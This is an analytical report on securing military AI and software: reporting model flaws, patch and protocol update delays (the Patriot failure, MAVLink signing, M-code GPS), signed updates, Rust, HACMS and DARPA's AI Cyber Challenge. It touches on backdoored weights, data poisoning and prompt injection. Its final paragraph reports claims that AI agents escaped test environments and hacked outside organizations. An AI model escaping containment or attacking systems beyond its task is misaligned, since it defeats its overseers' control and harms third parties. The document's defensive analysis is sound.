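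The note also had no CVE identifier. Three of the people who wrote it considered, in the paper by Spring and colleagues, what would happen if such flaws received identifiers. They saw no trouble with bugs in machine-learning libraries, such as a memory error in TensorFlow, which the existing system already handled. They also thought that a trained model was fairly clearly a product that could receive an identifier, and that the rules of the time did not forbid one for an algorithm. MD5, an old method of computing checksums, was a precedent because it has an identifier for a weakness in the method itself.

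According to Spring and colleagues, when US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, "known" usually means listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with CVE identifiers. Agencies can therefore easily ignore a model flaw that has no identifier. But a single identifier for gradient descent would require every agency that uses a neural network to patch a flaw it can't patch. Agencies couldn't switch to a better method, as users of MD5 could, because neural networks have no comparable replacement.

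*Hacking AI*, which CSET published that December, warned that defenders often can't patch flaws that a model has learned. CSET's later report, *Securing AI*, argued that patches for models often fix a flaw only partly and are expensive or greatly reduce performance, so users will have to make security decisions that they now leave to suppliers. It compared the situation to running Windows XP after Microsoft stopped supporting it.

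In July 2022 CSET and a Stanford University programme brought together specialists from industry, universities, law and government to discuss how far the standard processes for software flaws could handle flaws in AI models. The resulting report by Musser and colleagues, co-written by the chief of testing at the Pentagon's AI office, describes four ways in which model flaws differ from ordinary software flaws. Model flaws arise from an interaction between data and training that is hard to predict. Repair may require costly retraining, may reduce performance on harmless inputs, or may be impossible. A flaw may exist in only some versions of a model, or disappear with the next update. And people often disagree about whether something is a flaw.

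Spring and colleagues illustrate the last difference with a person whose sunglasses confuse a facial-recognition system. The person may be attacking the system or may just be wearing sunglasses because it is sunny. Spring and colleagues would look at the surroundings to decide, because they hold that a vulnerability depends on how a system interacts with its environment. Confusing covered tanks with lorries is a minor fault in a model that counts traffic for a town council, but a vulnerability in one used over a battlefield.

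Despite the four differences, the workshop's participants didn't think model flaws needed a separate set of processes. They recommended extending the existing ones, but expected that owners would more often leave systems with known flaws running and rely on mitigations. Andrew Lohn, who wrote the primer *Hacking AI*, helped organize the workshop, as did Jonathan Spring. The recommendation conflicts with the primer less than it seems to, because a flaw can be worth reporting through the usual channels even if nobody can repair it. For example, the drone's operators could respond to a warning by checking covered vehicles by eye, even without a patch.

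*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes the reporting of harms from AI as ad hoc and argues that flaws in models differ enough from software vulnerabilities to warrant a specialized reporting process.

A survey two years later suggests that the larger problem was that reports didn't reach everyone who needed them. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Only three systems let people report anonymously. Many researchers who had found flaws didn't know that some of these systems existed. Organizations that received a report did not pass it on by default, so someone who found a flaw common to many companies' models had to tell each company separately. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, and how and where the user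 had accessed it, but most forms asked only for the model's name.

Their answer is a form that can send one standard report to several developers, databases and coordinators. Avijit Ghosh, who had argued for a specialized process, was one of the lead authors. The result is something of a compromise, since AI flaws get a new reporting form but go through the existing disclosure system. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that reports can go to CERT/CC, whose experts can arrange disclosure with every affected supplier and issue CVE identifiers. Lauren McIlvenny, a director at the institute that houses CERT/CC, thinks many AI flaws have probably gone unreported. The form is new, and its designers haven't yet shown that it leads to faster repairs.

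Most of this reporting system is public, so it would help a military programme mainly with the commercial models and libraries it uses. A flaw in a recognizer built only for the drone would stay inside classified channels, where most other programmes would not see it. The new form can produce a report without storing or sending it, and its software is open source. An armed force could therefore, in principle, run a copy on a closed network and at least keep its reports in one format.

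CSET also recommends that vulnerability reports include a working example of the attack more often, which is harder to reconcile with secrecy. Users of ordinary software can often tell from the version number whether a system is vulnerable, but *Securing AI* suggests that when each user has adapted a model, trying the attack may be the only way to find out. If two brigades have each fine-tuned the drone's model on their own terrain, a camouflage pattern that fools one model may not fool the other, and both brigades need the pattern to test theirs. The army would then have to circulate instructions for defeating its own drone, possibly months before it had a retrained model to distribute.

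## How do patches and protocol updates reach systems in service?

Patches reach military systems after testing, approval and delivery, which can take much longer than writing the patch. In February 1991, the US Army needed five days to correct a clock error in its Patriot air-defence system and another ten to get the correction to Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia. It arrived the day after a missile killed 28 Americans there. Updates that require both ends of a link to change, such as new radio protocols and satellite signals, can take decades.

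### From a repaired decoder to a drone in the field

Suppose the maintainers of the drone's picture decoder add the missing length check and publish a corrected version. The drone's maker has to notice the new version, build it into the drone's software and release the result. The army then has to test that release, approve it and install it on every aircraft. The table shows these steps, and its last column gives the extra work if the update also contains a retrained model.

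| Step | What happens | Common causes of delay | What a new model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor release | The maker builds the corrected decoder into a new version | Nobody has a list of the products that contain the old one | Collecting pictures and retraining |
| Security scan | Tools look for known flaws and malicious code | False alarms that someone has to investigate | Scanners can find code hidden in a model file, but not a backdoor in the weights |
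| Safety and mission test | Testers fly the drone with the new version | Too few aircraft, ranges and testers | New test pictures and a count of negative flips |
| Authorization to operate | An official decides whether to accept the remaining risk | Incomplete evidence and a queue of other systems | Evidence has to come from tests, because reading the weights reveals little |
| Transfer to isolated networks | Staff carry the files across and check them at each boundary | Couriers, inspections and missing paperwork | Files that may be too large for a field link |
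| Installation | The unit takes each drone out of service | Operations that can't spare the aircraft | Storage for both the old and the new weights |
| Confirmation | The unit reports which version each drone is running | Aircraft in storage, in repair or out of contact | Teaching operators which mistakes have changed |

Armed forces seldom publish how long these steps take. In a hypothetical case, an update might need 3 days for the release, 2 for the scan, 20 for tests, 30 for authorization, 5 for transfer and 14 until the unit can spare its drones, for a total of 74 days. Halving the scan time would save 1 day, while halving the authorization time would save 15. Some steps can also overlap, since the official's staff can read test results as they come in.

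The enemy may also benefit from those 74 days. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source decoder and work out what the maintainers repaired, so attackers can learn where to look while the army is still testing the fix.

Authorization is slow partly because the official must accept the risk that remains in a specific system. Engineers first describe the system and its security controls, assessors check the controls, and the programme lists the weaknesses it hasn't yet repaired. The official's approval applies to the system as described, so a substantial change can reopen the decision. The official may have to answer for approving a bad update but probably won't for asking for another month of evidence, which encourages delay. The Pentagon also allows continuous authorization, in which the official approves a team's way of building, scanning and monitoring software instead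 of judging every release separately.

Automated checks could shorten the wait for approval. The National Academies committee advises defence programmes to "use automatically verified evidence, when possible, not manually vetted documents". A program could run the decoder on the test pictures and attach the results to the request for approval. The same program could run a new vehicle recognizer on thousands of pictures, but someone would first have to collect and label pictures of the places and vehicles the drone will encounter.

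An update's size matters most during transfer. Staff bring files into a network isolated from the internet on disks or through a device that passes data in one direction. A unit in the field may then have to receive them over a slow radio link. At one million bits a second, a 200-kilobyte decoder patch takes under two seconds to send. A vehicle recognizer with 25 million weights of one byte each takes over three minutes, and a language model with 70 billion such weights takes six and a half days. Programmers often shrink code updates by sending only the parts that differ from the old version. Retraining changes most of a model's weights a little, so this method works badly for retrained models unless the engineers confined the training to a small additional set of weights.

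Operators also need to know which of the model's mistakes have changed. A short briefing with pictures of typical new errors would help, but the programme can write one only if it has compared the old and new models picture by picture.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

A Patriot radar follows a missile by predicting where it will appear next and processing only the echoes from that area. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran searched the wrong area for an incoming Iraqi Scud, a short-range ballistic missile, and did not engage it. The Scud hit an Army barracks. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a rounding error in the battery's computer. The failure involved neither tampering nor machine learning.

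The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict the Scud's position, the computer had to convert that count into seconds, including the fraction. Its registers, the small stores in which it did arithmetic, held only 24 bits. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, so the converted time came out slightly too small. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 0.0000000954 seconds for each tenth on the clock. After 100 hours, the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, which gives

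3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A Scud travels a long way in a third of a second. GAO calculated how far the range gate moved from the centre of the target:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

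The distances are based on a speed of about 2,000 metres a second. GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour (about 1,680 metres a second), at which the shift after 100 hours would still be about 575 metres.

The Patriot's designers built it to shoot down Soviet aircraft flying at up to about Mach 2, and to move after a few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, crews kept it at fixed sites, ran it for longer than the designers had expected, and used it against missiles that flew at Mach 5.

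On 11 February, the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after 8 hours. Officials there told GAO that the system loses a Scud when the shift reaches 50%. The shift grows in proportion to time, so the limit was 8 × 50/20, or 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran ran for over 100. Army officials did not calculate this limit at the time because they assumed that other crews weren't running their systems for 8 hours or more.

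The office released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later it warned users that very long run times could shift the range gate, but did not specify how long. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February. Army officials attributed the delay to the time it took to arrange air and ground transport during a war.

Slow delivery and the vague warning were therefore both causes of the deaths. Restarting a battery took 60 to 90 seconds and set its clock back to zero. Restarts every few hours would have kept the timing error small without new software, and the instruction could have been sent to crews by radio. GAO doesn't establish that a battery with an accurate clock would have destroyed the Scud, but this battery had no chance because it couldn't track the missile.

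The case also shows why crews hesitate to change a working system. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and each installation shut a battery down for at least one to two hours. American commanders had also declined to attach data recorders because they feared an unexpected shutdown, so the Army had to learn about the error from Israeli recordings.

### When both ends of a link have to change

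The Army could correct the software in one Patriot battery without changing the others. A protocol, the set of rules machines use to exchange messages, is harder to update because a new version works only if both sender and receiver support it.

MAVLink is an open protocol that many small drones use to exchange commands and reports with a ground station. Its first version had no way to prove who had sent a message. The second added optional signatures, which MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes in detail. The sender and receiver share a secret key of 32 bytes. The sender attaches 13 bytes to each message: one for the link, six for the time and six for the signature, which is

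signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + message + link number + time)

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any data into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows how to reverse it. The receiver recalculates the signature to check it, and uses the time to reject recorded orders that an enemy sends again. There are about 281 trillion possible signatures, so a forger who sent 1,000 random guesses a second would need thousands of years on average. Signing doesn't hide the message, however, so an enemy can still read it.

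Signing is difficult to introduce because all the equipment has to support it. *MAVLink Message Signing*, from the open-source autopilot project PX4, explains that the ground station, the autopilot and any attached computer, camera or camera mount share one key. A MAVLink program that doesn't support signing must discard signed messages, so an old camera may stop responding when someone turns signing on. After turning it on, one drone owner found that an older display showed zeros for everything except the flight mode, and decided to turn signing off again. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, lets a user leave a port on the first version of the protocol for such a device, but warns that this port then has no protection.

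Suppose a drone has four parts that exchange MAVLink messages, and each part independently has a 90% chance of supporting signatures. About 66% of such drones can sign every message. If a ground station controls ten of them, the chance that all ten can do so is only about 1.5%. Its operator will probably keep accepting unsigned messages, and the autopilots may have to accept them too. An enemy can then send unsigned messages, even to a drone with the newest equipment.

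Protocol designers make such exceptions deliberately. PX4 always accepts unsigned messages about radio status, nearby air traffic and collision threats, because the devices that send them may not support signing. Accepting them is sensible for safety, but the autopilot can't verify who sent them. An army with a mixed fleet could limit the risk by listing the individual aircraft that may still use the old mode and setting an end date for each exception.

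Signing is also off unless someone enables it. In March 2026, PX4 received a CVE identifier for this. According to the record in GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, anyone who can reach the drone's MAVLink interface when signing is off can send it any message, including one that opens a command line on the autopilot. The record listed no known exploitation when it appeared, but rated the possible impact as total. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, passes on PX4's advice to enable signing on every link except USB. The remedy was therefore already in the software, but users had to switch it on and distribute keys. The record concerns a civilian product and doesn't connect the flaw to any military aircraft.

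Distributing signing keys takes a lot of work. PX4 now accepts a key only over a USB cable. Under an earlier edition of its instructions, an aircraft without a key could accept its first one over any link, so an enemy in radio range could have supplied it. PX4 also offers no way to replace a lost key by software alone, since an attacker could use the same method. If connecting a drone and setting its key takes ten minutes, 500 drones need about 83 hours. The key is stored on a removable memory card, so anyone who recovers a crashed drone can read it and forge messages to every aircraft that shares the key. Giving each aircraft its own key would limit the exposure to that aircraft, but there would be more keys to manage.

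### Military GPS receivers

The US military has spent more than two decades moving to M-code, an encrypted GPS signal that resists jamming and is much harder to imitate than the civilian one. M-code needs satellites that broadcast it, a ground system that controls them and receivers that can decode it. The first satellite able to broadcast M-code was launched in 2005. GAO's *GPS Modernization* (2024) found that delays in the ground system and receivers still prevented widespread use.

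The replacement ground system, OCX, was due in early 2016, according to DOT&E. The Space Force accepted it from the contractor in July 2025 after years of factory testing, then began testing it with the rest of the GPS network. By January 2026 it had cost about $6.27 billion. Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system, citing ‘insurmountable’ challenges* (2026) reports that officials ended the project on 17 April because it couldn't deliver what they needed in time at an acceptable risk. The old ground system remains in use, and engineers had already upgraded it to provide the core of M-code. The upgrade kept the earlier civilian and military services, so older receivers continue to work.

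In announcing a new receiver, BAE Systems (2026) counts more than 650,000 units of its previous portable model since 2004 and promises to keep supporting them. The new receiver fits the old mounts and cables. The company says installation takes less than two minutes on average and requires no change to the vehicle's software. If that figure is right, installing 650,000 receivers would take about 22,000 hours, or a year's work for eleven people. For these vehicles, developing and buying the receiver was evidently the slow part.

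M-code receivers are harder to fit to aircraft because they have to work with other equipment on board. The Vanguard USA's *GAO finds Pentagon GPS backup efforts fragmented* summarizes an October 2026 GAO review that found continuing development and integration problems with aviation receivers, although the Army and Navy were already fitting M-code receivers to ground vehicles, ships and Army aircraft. Some aircraft and ground vehicles may not get the receivers until the 2040s or later. SatNews' *GAO Report Finds Full Deployment of Secure Military GPS Receivers Delayed* (2026) puts full deployment at 2049 and beyond.

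GAO also expects some bombs and missiles to get M-code before the aircraft, ships and vehicles that launch them. A launcher usually passes its position to the weapon, so the mismatch could cause problems before and after launch. A weapon with a secure receiver could also rely at first on a position from a less secure one, so it wouldn't get the full benefit of M-code until its launcher was upgraded too.

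### The update channel as a target

An enemy who can send the drone an update doesn't need any other flaw, because the update tool exists to replace the drone's software. The tool should therefore refuse any file without a valid signature from the maker.

Update signatures normally use two keys. The maker keeps a private key that creates signatures, and each drone carries a public key that can only check them. Unlike MAVLink's shared key, the public key doesn't help an enemy who captures a drone to forge signatures. Anyone who obtained the private key could sign a malicious update, so the maker should keep it in a separate device that signs files without releasing the key, and require two people to approve each use. The army can add a second signature after its own tests and set the drones to reject any update that lacks either signature. An intruder in the maker's build system, like the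 one who published the malicious LiteLLM release, would then also have to get the file past the army's testers.

Requiring two signatures on an update is less useful for a model than for code, because reviewers can't check changed weights by reading them. Reviewers who approve the file are in effect vouching for the training data, the training process and the tests.

An old software version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an enemy who obtains a copy may be able to reinstall it and exploit the flaw. To prevent this, the drone can store the lowest version number it will accept in memory that only allows the number to rise.

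That protection conflicts with rollback, the ability to return to an earlier version when a new one misbehaves. Suppose version 7 has the faulty decoder, version 8 repairs it and version 9 brings a new model that turns out to miss lorries in snow. If the drone refuses everything older than its current version, the unit is stuck with the bad model. If it accepts any signed version, an enemy can bring back the faulty decoder. The army can instead set the minimum version at 8 and raise it only when a version becomes too dangerous to run. The unit can then return from 9 to 8, but nobody can install 7.

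Rollback works best if the drone has two storage areas, so that it can keep the old version in one while the update tool writes the new version to the other. The tool then restarts the drone and runs a short test, perhaps by decoding a stored picture and labelling ten known vehicles. If the test fails, the drone automatically returns to the old version. Such a short test will catch a model that doesn't load properly, but probably not one that performs poorly on lorries in snow, so operators also need a way to order a rollback weeks later. They should restore the old label list and threshold along with the old weights, because testers checked those parts together.

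An enemy may block updates to a drone, which would then keep flying with its old software and report no error. If each release carries a signed date by which the drone should have received notice of the next one, the drone can warn its operator when that date passes. It should still be able to fly after that date, because otherwise an enemy could ground it just by jamming the update link.

Phones and other civilian devices commonly use signed updates, minimum versions and spare storage. Public sources don't show how many military systems do.

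### How fast should updates go?

In his September 2026 speech, Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, the Pentagon's cyber defence commander, argued that operators should stop putting off patches and new versions of operating systems. DefenseScoop quotes him as saying that for three decades the military had "postponed and deferred" the maintenance of its networks, although it would never treat a tank or an aircraft that way. He also said that the number of zero-days had grown tenfold. The article doesn't give a source for that figure, but faster discovery of flaws would shorten the time an army can safely delay a patch.

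Congress has addressed part of the delay. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that section 1521 sets mandatory deadlines for authorizing officials' work on cloud-hosted platforms, services and applications. A portal such as GenAI.mil could benefit if it qualifies, but the deadlines presumably wouldn't apply to software on board a drone. They also don't cover the testing that comes before the official's work, and an official who lacks evidence could meet a deadline by refusing authorization. Section 1503 may help with the maintenance that Stanton described, because it requires the department to classify its technical debt and use the result in budget decisions.

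The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy set a goal of putting the newest commercial AI models into use within 30 days of public release. Newer language models generally resist prompt injection better, so delay leaves systems more vulnerable to it. But a new model is a much larger change than a patch. Thirty days may be enough to test a writing assistant whose users read every draft, but it is short for a model that directs an agent, because testers have to try the model with each tool the agent can use.

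The argument for caution is that a faulty update can leave troops without a radio or an air-defence battery during an attack, which is far more serious than losing an afternoon's work on an office computer. The Space Force accepted OCX after years of factory tests that had left some problems unresolved, and cancelled it nine months later, after trials with the wider GPS network. Stanton's own warning about agents that change network settings reflects the same concern.

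A simple comparison shows when more testing is worth the wait. Let h be the chance that an enemy exploits the known flaw on a given day, and L the resulting loss. Let B be the loss if a bad update goes into service, and Δp the amount by which another day of testing lowers the chance of that. One more day of testing is worthwhile as long as

Δp × B > h × L

Suppose the two losses are equal and h is 0.5%. If the first days of testing each lower the chance of a bad update by two percentage points, the army should keep testing. After two weeks, another day may lower it by only 0.1 points, and the army should then release the patch. If the enemy is already using the flaw, h may jump to 10%, and even the first day of testing adds more risk than it removes. These numbers are invented, and a real programme could only estimate them roughly.

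An army can also make fast updates safer by reducing B. If it installs the new version on 25 of its 500 drones first, a bad update affects 5% of the fleet. Restoring the old version on those 25 within minutes would reduce the loss further. Both measures depend on noticing the problem, which is easy when a drone won't start but much harder when its model starts missing one kind of vehicle.

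## What reduces the number of exploitable flaws, and how well is it shown to work?

Writing new code in a memory-safe language has the best measured results of any remedy. Google's memory-safe code has about a thousandth as many flaws of one dangerous class as its older code. Formal verification has kept professional attackers out of real aircraft, but it is affordable only for small programs. AI tools can now find and repair many code flaws cheaply, though attackers can use similar tools. None of these methods repairs flaws that an AI model learns in training, and only some of them help when designers have trusted the wrong people or programs.

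### Memory-safe languages

Rust, a memory-safe language, prevents overflows like the one in the drone's decoder, which C allows. Before a Rust program reads or writes at a position in a block of memory, it checks that the position is inside the block, and stops if it isn't. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, also tracks which part of the program owns each block and rejects code that might use a block after releasing it. A hostile picture could still crash a decoder written in Rust, but it couldn't overwrite the list of label names.

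Google has measured the effect in Android, where it now writes much of its new low-level code in Rust. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 a year by the time of a 2024 disclosure. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that they fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025.

Android contains about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical rate for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million, which is 5,000 times as high, although Vander Stoep claims only a reduction of more than 1,000 times. One flaw is too few to estimate a rate reliably, and people have had less time to find flaws in the newer code. But even if Google had missed another 49, the rate would be 10 per million lines, still a hundredfold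 reduction.

The one flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes pictures. The overflow was in a section of code marked "unsafe", where Rust lets programmers bypass some of its checks. These sections make up about 4% of Android's Rust code. Google caught the flaw before release. Android's memory allocator also leaves protected gaps around large blocks, which would have turned the overflow into a crash. A drone maker that bought a Rust decoder would still need to review its unsafe sections.

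Programmers can benefit from Rust without rewriting all their old code. Google (2024) estimates that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. If flaws disappear at a steady rate, half are gone in roughly two to three years, so using Rust for new code prevents most of the flaws that would otherwise appear. But old code gets safer because people keep finding and fixing its flaws. Many outsiders study Android, but few will ever study a tracker written for one military drone, so its old flaws may last much longer. Rewriting the parts that enemy data reaches first in Rust would make sense for such a system. Google has done this in Chromium, the basis of its web browser, by replacing the parsers for PNG pictures, web fonts and a common data format.

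Switching from C++ to Rust, a memory-safe language, doesn't seem to slow programmers down. Google withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and Rust changes spent 25% less time in review. The National Academies committee recommends memory-safe languages for defence software, at least in the short term.

Memory-safe languages do not prevent flaws unrelated to memory safety. Python is memory-safe, but loading a malicious pickle file can run an attacker's commands. Rust also would not have stopped users of the Army's NGC2 prototype from opening every file.

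### The HACMS trials

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its written specification. The proof covers every input the specification allows, not only those that somebody tested. Another program usually checks each step.

DARPA tried this on military vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ended in 2017. The programme's aircraft were a small commercial quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that a red team first spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. The team could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and take control.

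Engineers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software and proved three main properties: the software was memory-safe, it discarded every message that was malformed or lacked proof of its sender, and any valid message that reached the aircraft would eventually reach the motor controller. The red team got another six weeks, with all the source code and design documents, and could not break in.

For the next, harder test, the engineers installed seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware), on the mission computers of both aircraft. Its developers had proved that its code matched its specification and that it could keep programs in separate compartments. One compartment held the software that communicated with the ground station. The other ran ordinary Linux with an unverified camera program, because real aircraft will always carry some unverified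 software. DARPA gave the red team full administrator control of the Linux compartment. After six weeks, the team couldn't break out of that compartment or disturb the flight of either vehicle. When the team attacked the quadcopter in the air, it destroyed the camera program, but the aircraft kept flying normally.

Testers also attacked the helicopter in flight, through rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attack compromised some subsystems but didn't affect safe flight, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019).

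An AI drone's vehicle recognizer would have roughly the same place in the system as that camera program. This separation would stop an attacker who had taken over the recognizer from steering the drone, but the attacker could still change "tank" to "lorry" inside the compartment. Covering a vehicle with a tarpaulin would also remain as effective against the recognizer as before.

### What the proofs left out

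The HACMS proofs assumed that the hardware was correct, and the main break-in tests excluded attackers with physical access. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues explain in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the aircraft had to obey any command from an authorized user, even one that would destroy it. The proof therefore didn't protect against an enemy who stole a user's identity. The engineers also couldn't prevent jamming, though they could specify what the aircraft did when it lost contact.

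Some important software was not formally verified. The helicopter's flight-control computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system, because the computer's hardware required it. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the mission computer shielded the flight-control computer from outside contact. They also left most of the tool that assembled the final software unverified.

The red team's account is less positive than the managers'. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) reports that the engineers achieved an unprecedented level of security against many important kinds of attack, but that vulnerabilities remained at the end. Some were in communications, much of which HACMS had excluded early on. Others arose because people who weren't experts in the tools expected guarantees that the tools didn't provide.

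The remaining group of flaws came from specifications that didn't match what the designers wanted. One air vehicle left its geofence, the boundary it was supposed to stay inside. Testers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its specification modelled its braking poorly. Fisher and colleagues say that the helicopter's geofence software was proved correct, and that neither a disloyal maintenance worker nor an infected camera could make the aircraft leave its zone. Draper doesn't identify the air vehicle, so the accounts may concern different aircraft. Both could also be true of the same aircraft, since software can match a wrong specification.

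The specification is the hardest part for a vehicle recognizer because, although engineers can define a valid message exactly, nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a tank.

Proving all code correct would take too much work. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, which took two person-years to design and write. Proving it correct took another 11 person-years and 480,000 lines of proof. At that rate, proving the 82.6 million lines in the 48 AI projects that Cesarano and Monperrus measured would take about 90,000 person-years. Other verified programs needed less effort per line, but Fisher and colleagues still advise against verifying all code. They recommend concentrating on components that protect the rest, such as kernels and compilers.

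DARPA (2025) says that the HACMS tools are publicly available and that parts of the US government and the defence and commercial industries have adopted them. This shows that the technique is used outside the laboratory, but not how many aircraft in service have it.

### Component inventories

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product and their versions. It saves time after someone finds a flaw, but doesn't remove any flaws itself. When the maintainers of the drone's decoder publish a fix, an army with good lists can search for every system that contains the old version. Without such lists, it has to ask each supplier, and some may not know.

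Inventories work less well for trained models. A checksum in the inventory confirms that a weights file is the one the supplier issued, but Cesarano and Monperrus point out that it does not show how the supplier produced the file.

Inventories also miss dependencies between parts that must behave compatibly. A small set of added weights works only with the exact model it was trained on, and a search index works only with the model that converted its documents into numbers. Package managers block combinations of libraries whose declared versions conflict, but nothing comparable enforces these links. The drone's new weights might produce scores in a different order from the old ones. If the drone kept its old list of label names, it could identify every tank as a lorry, even though the inventory correctly listed both files.

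Tracing a problem forward, from a dataset to the models trained on it, is just as difficult. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. They recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible, but no software linked the collection to all the models derived from it. Existing AI bills of materials describe individual models and datasets but don't link each dataset to all the models derived from it. An army that discovered poisoned pictures in a public collection of vehicle photographs would have the same difficulty finding the affected models.

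Cesarano and Monperrus suggest separating the steps that anyone can repeat exactly from the training. For example, an inspector with the full-size weights could repeat the rounding that shrinks the drone's model and compare the result with the drone's file, but would still have to trust the training. They also want systems to record which version of every part produced each answer. These proposals are sensible, but Cesarano and Monperrus don't report a trial showing that better inventories lead to faster repairs or fewer break-ins.

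### The AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2025, DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to build systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code.

Most of the systems combined language models with fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. A system first tried to find an input that triggered a flaw, to prove the flaw was real. A language model then looked for the cause and wrote a patch. The system rebuilt the program, tried the triggering input again and usually ran the project's own tests. If anything failed, it wrote another patch.

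DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the overall results, and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows which languages the repaired real flaws were in:

| | Planted flaws | Real flaws the organizers hadn't planted |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 63 | Unknown |
| Found | 54 (86%) | 18 (6 in C, 12 in Java) |
| Patched | 43 (68%) | 11 (all in Java) |

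The presentation gives lower percentages, 77% found and 61% patched, because the organizers then believed they had planted 70 flaws. DARPA later corrected the total. The combined systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% of all planted flaws and patched 25% of all planted flaws.

The languages matter because, as Cofer and colleagues note, C and C++ are still the most common for embedded systems such as flight computers. The contestants patched none of the six real flaws in C, though the maintainers of one project independently found and patched theirs. Six cases are too few to conclude that AI is bad at repairing C, and the systems did about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws.

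DARPA's best-known figure is a cost of about $152 per task. According to the presentation, this is the cost of each *successful* task, which could be a proof, a patch, an assessment of a bug report, or a related set of these. The seven teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw patched. The $8,300 figure overstates the cost of a patch, since the teams duplicated one another's work and the money also paid for everything else they found. But an army would probably need to budget more than $152 per repaired flaw.

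The final scores are a poor guide to which system repaired code best, because the systems differed mainly in whether they kept running, according to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space and may have made two of them fail. Most teams had patch accuracy above 75%, but two had 31.7% and 23.3%, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on a few tasks. Even with accuracy somewhat above 75%, an army would have to reject many patches. Only two teams fuzzed the repaired program again to look for incomplete fixes.

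The work continued on ordinary software, and by March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Linux and Android, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to adopt the tools. Theori, the third-placed team, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them, and its researcher Tyler Nighswander called permissions the biggest limitation. Trail of Bits, which came second, had to build a new system to examine medical devices because AI has trouble with compiled programs without source code. An army would have the same problem with a weapon it bought without the source code.

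### The Pentagon's use of Mythos

On 12 May 2026, CNA reported that the Pentagon was deploying a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to find and patch vulnerabilities across the US government. Anthropic had not released the model publicly but let selected organizations use it for defence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the model's arrival a national security moment because such models let people find, patch and exploit old flaws faster.

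He gave no count of flaws found or repaired, so the report is evidence that the Pentagon uses Mythos but not that its networks have become safer. The open-source systems from DARPA's contest may be cheaper for some work. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on a commercial model and find only trivial bugs, though his firm makes a rival tool.

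### Which side gains more?

Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton's claim of a tenfold rise in zero-days is the starkest public statement of how much attackers have gained, but DefenseScoop gives no starting date for the rise. It is also unclear whether he meant flaws discovered or flaws used by attackers. If he meant flaws discovered, the rise might even be good news, provided defenders found most of the extra flaws and could repair them in time.

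His other claim, that attackers can now chain together flaws that once seemed insignificant, is easier to support. The vLLM attack chained two flaws, and the number of possible chains grows quickly. A network with 100 minor flaws has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Few of these would work as an attack, but a program can check far more of them than a person can. Defenders also benefit from repairing minor flaws, because fixing half of the 100 would leave only about an eighth of the groups of three.

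According to DefenseScoop, several AI companies have disclosed that their own agents escaped test environments and hacked outside organizations. These incidents show that agents can break into real systems, but not how well they would do against a well-defended military network.

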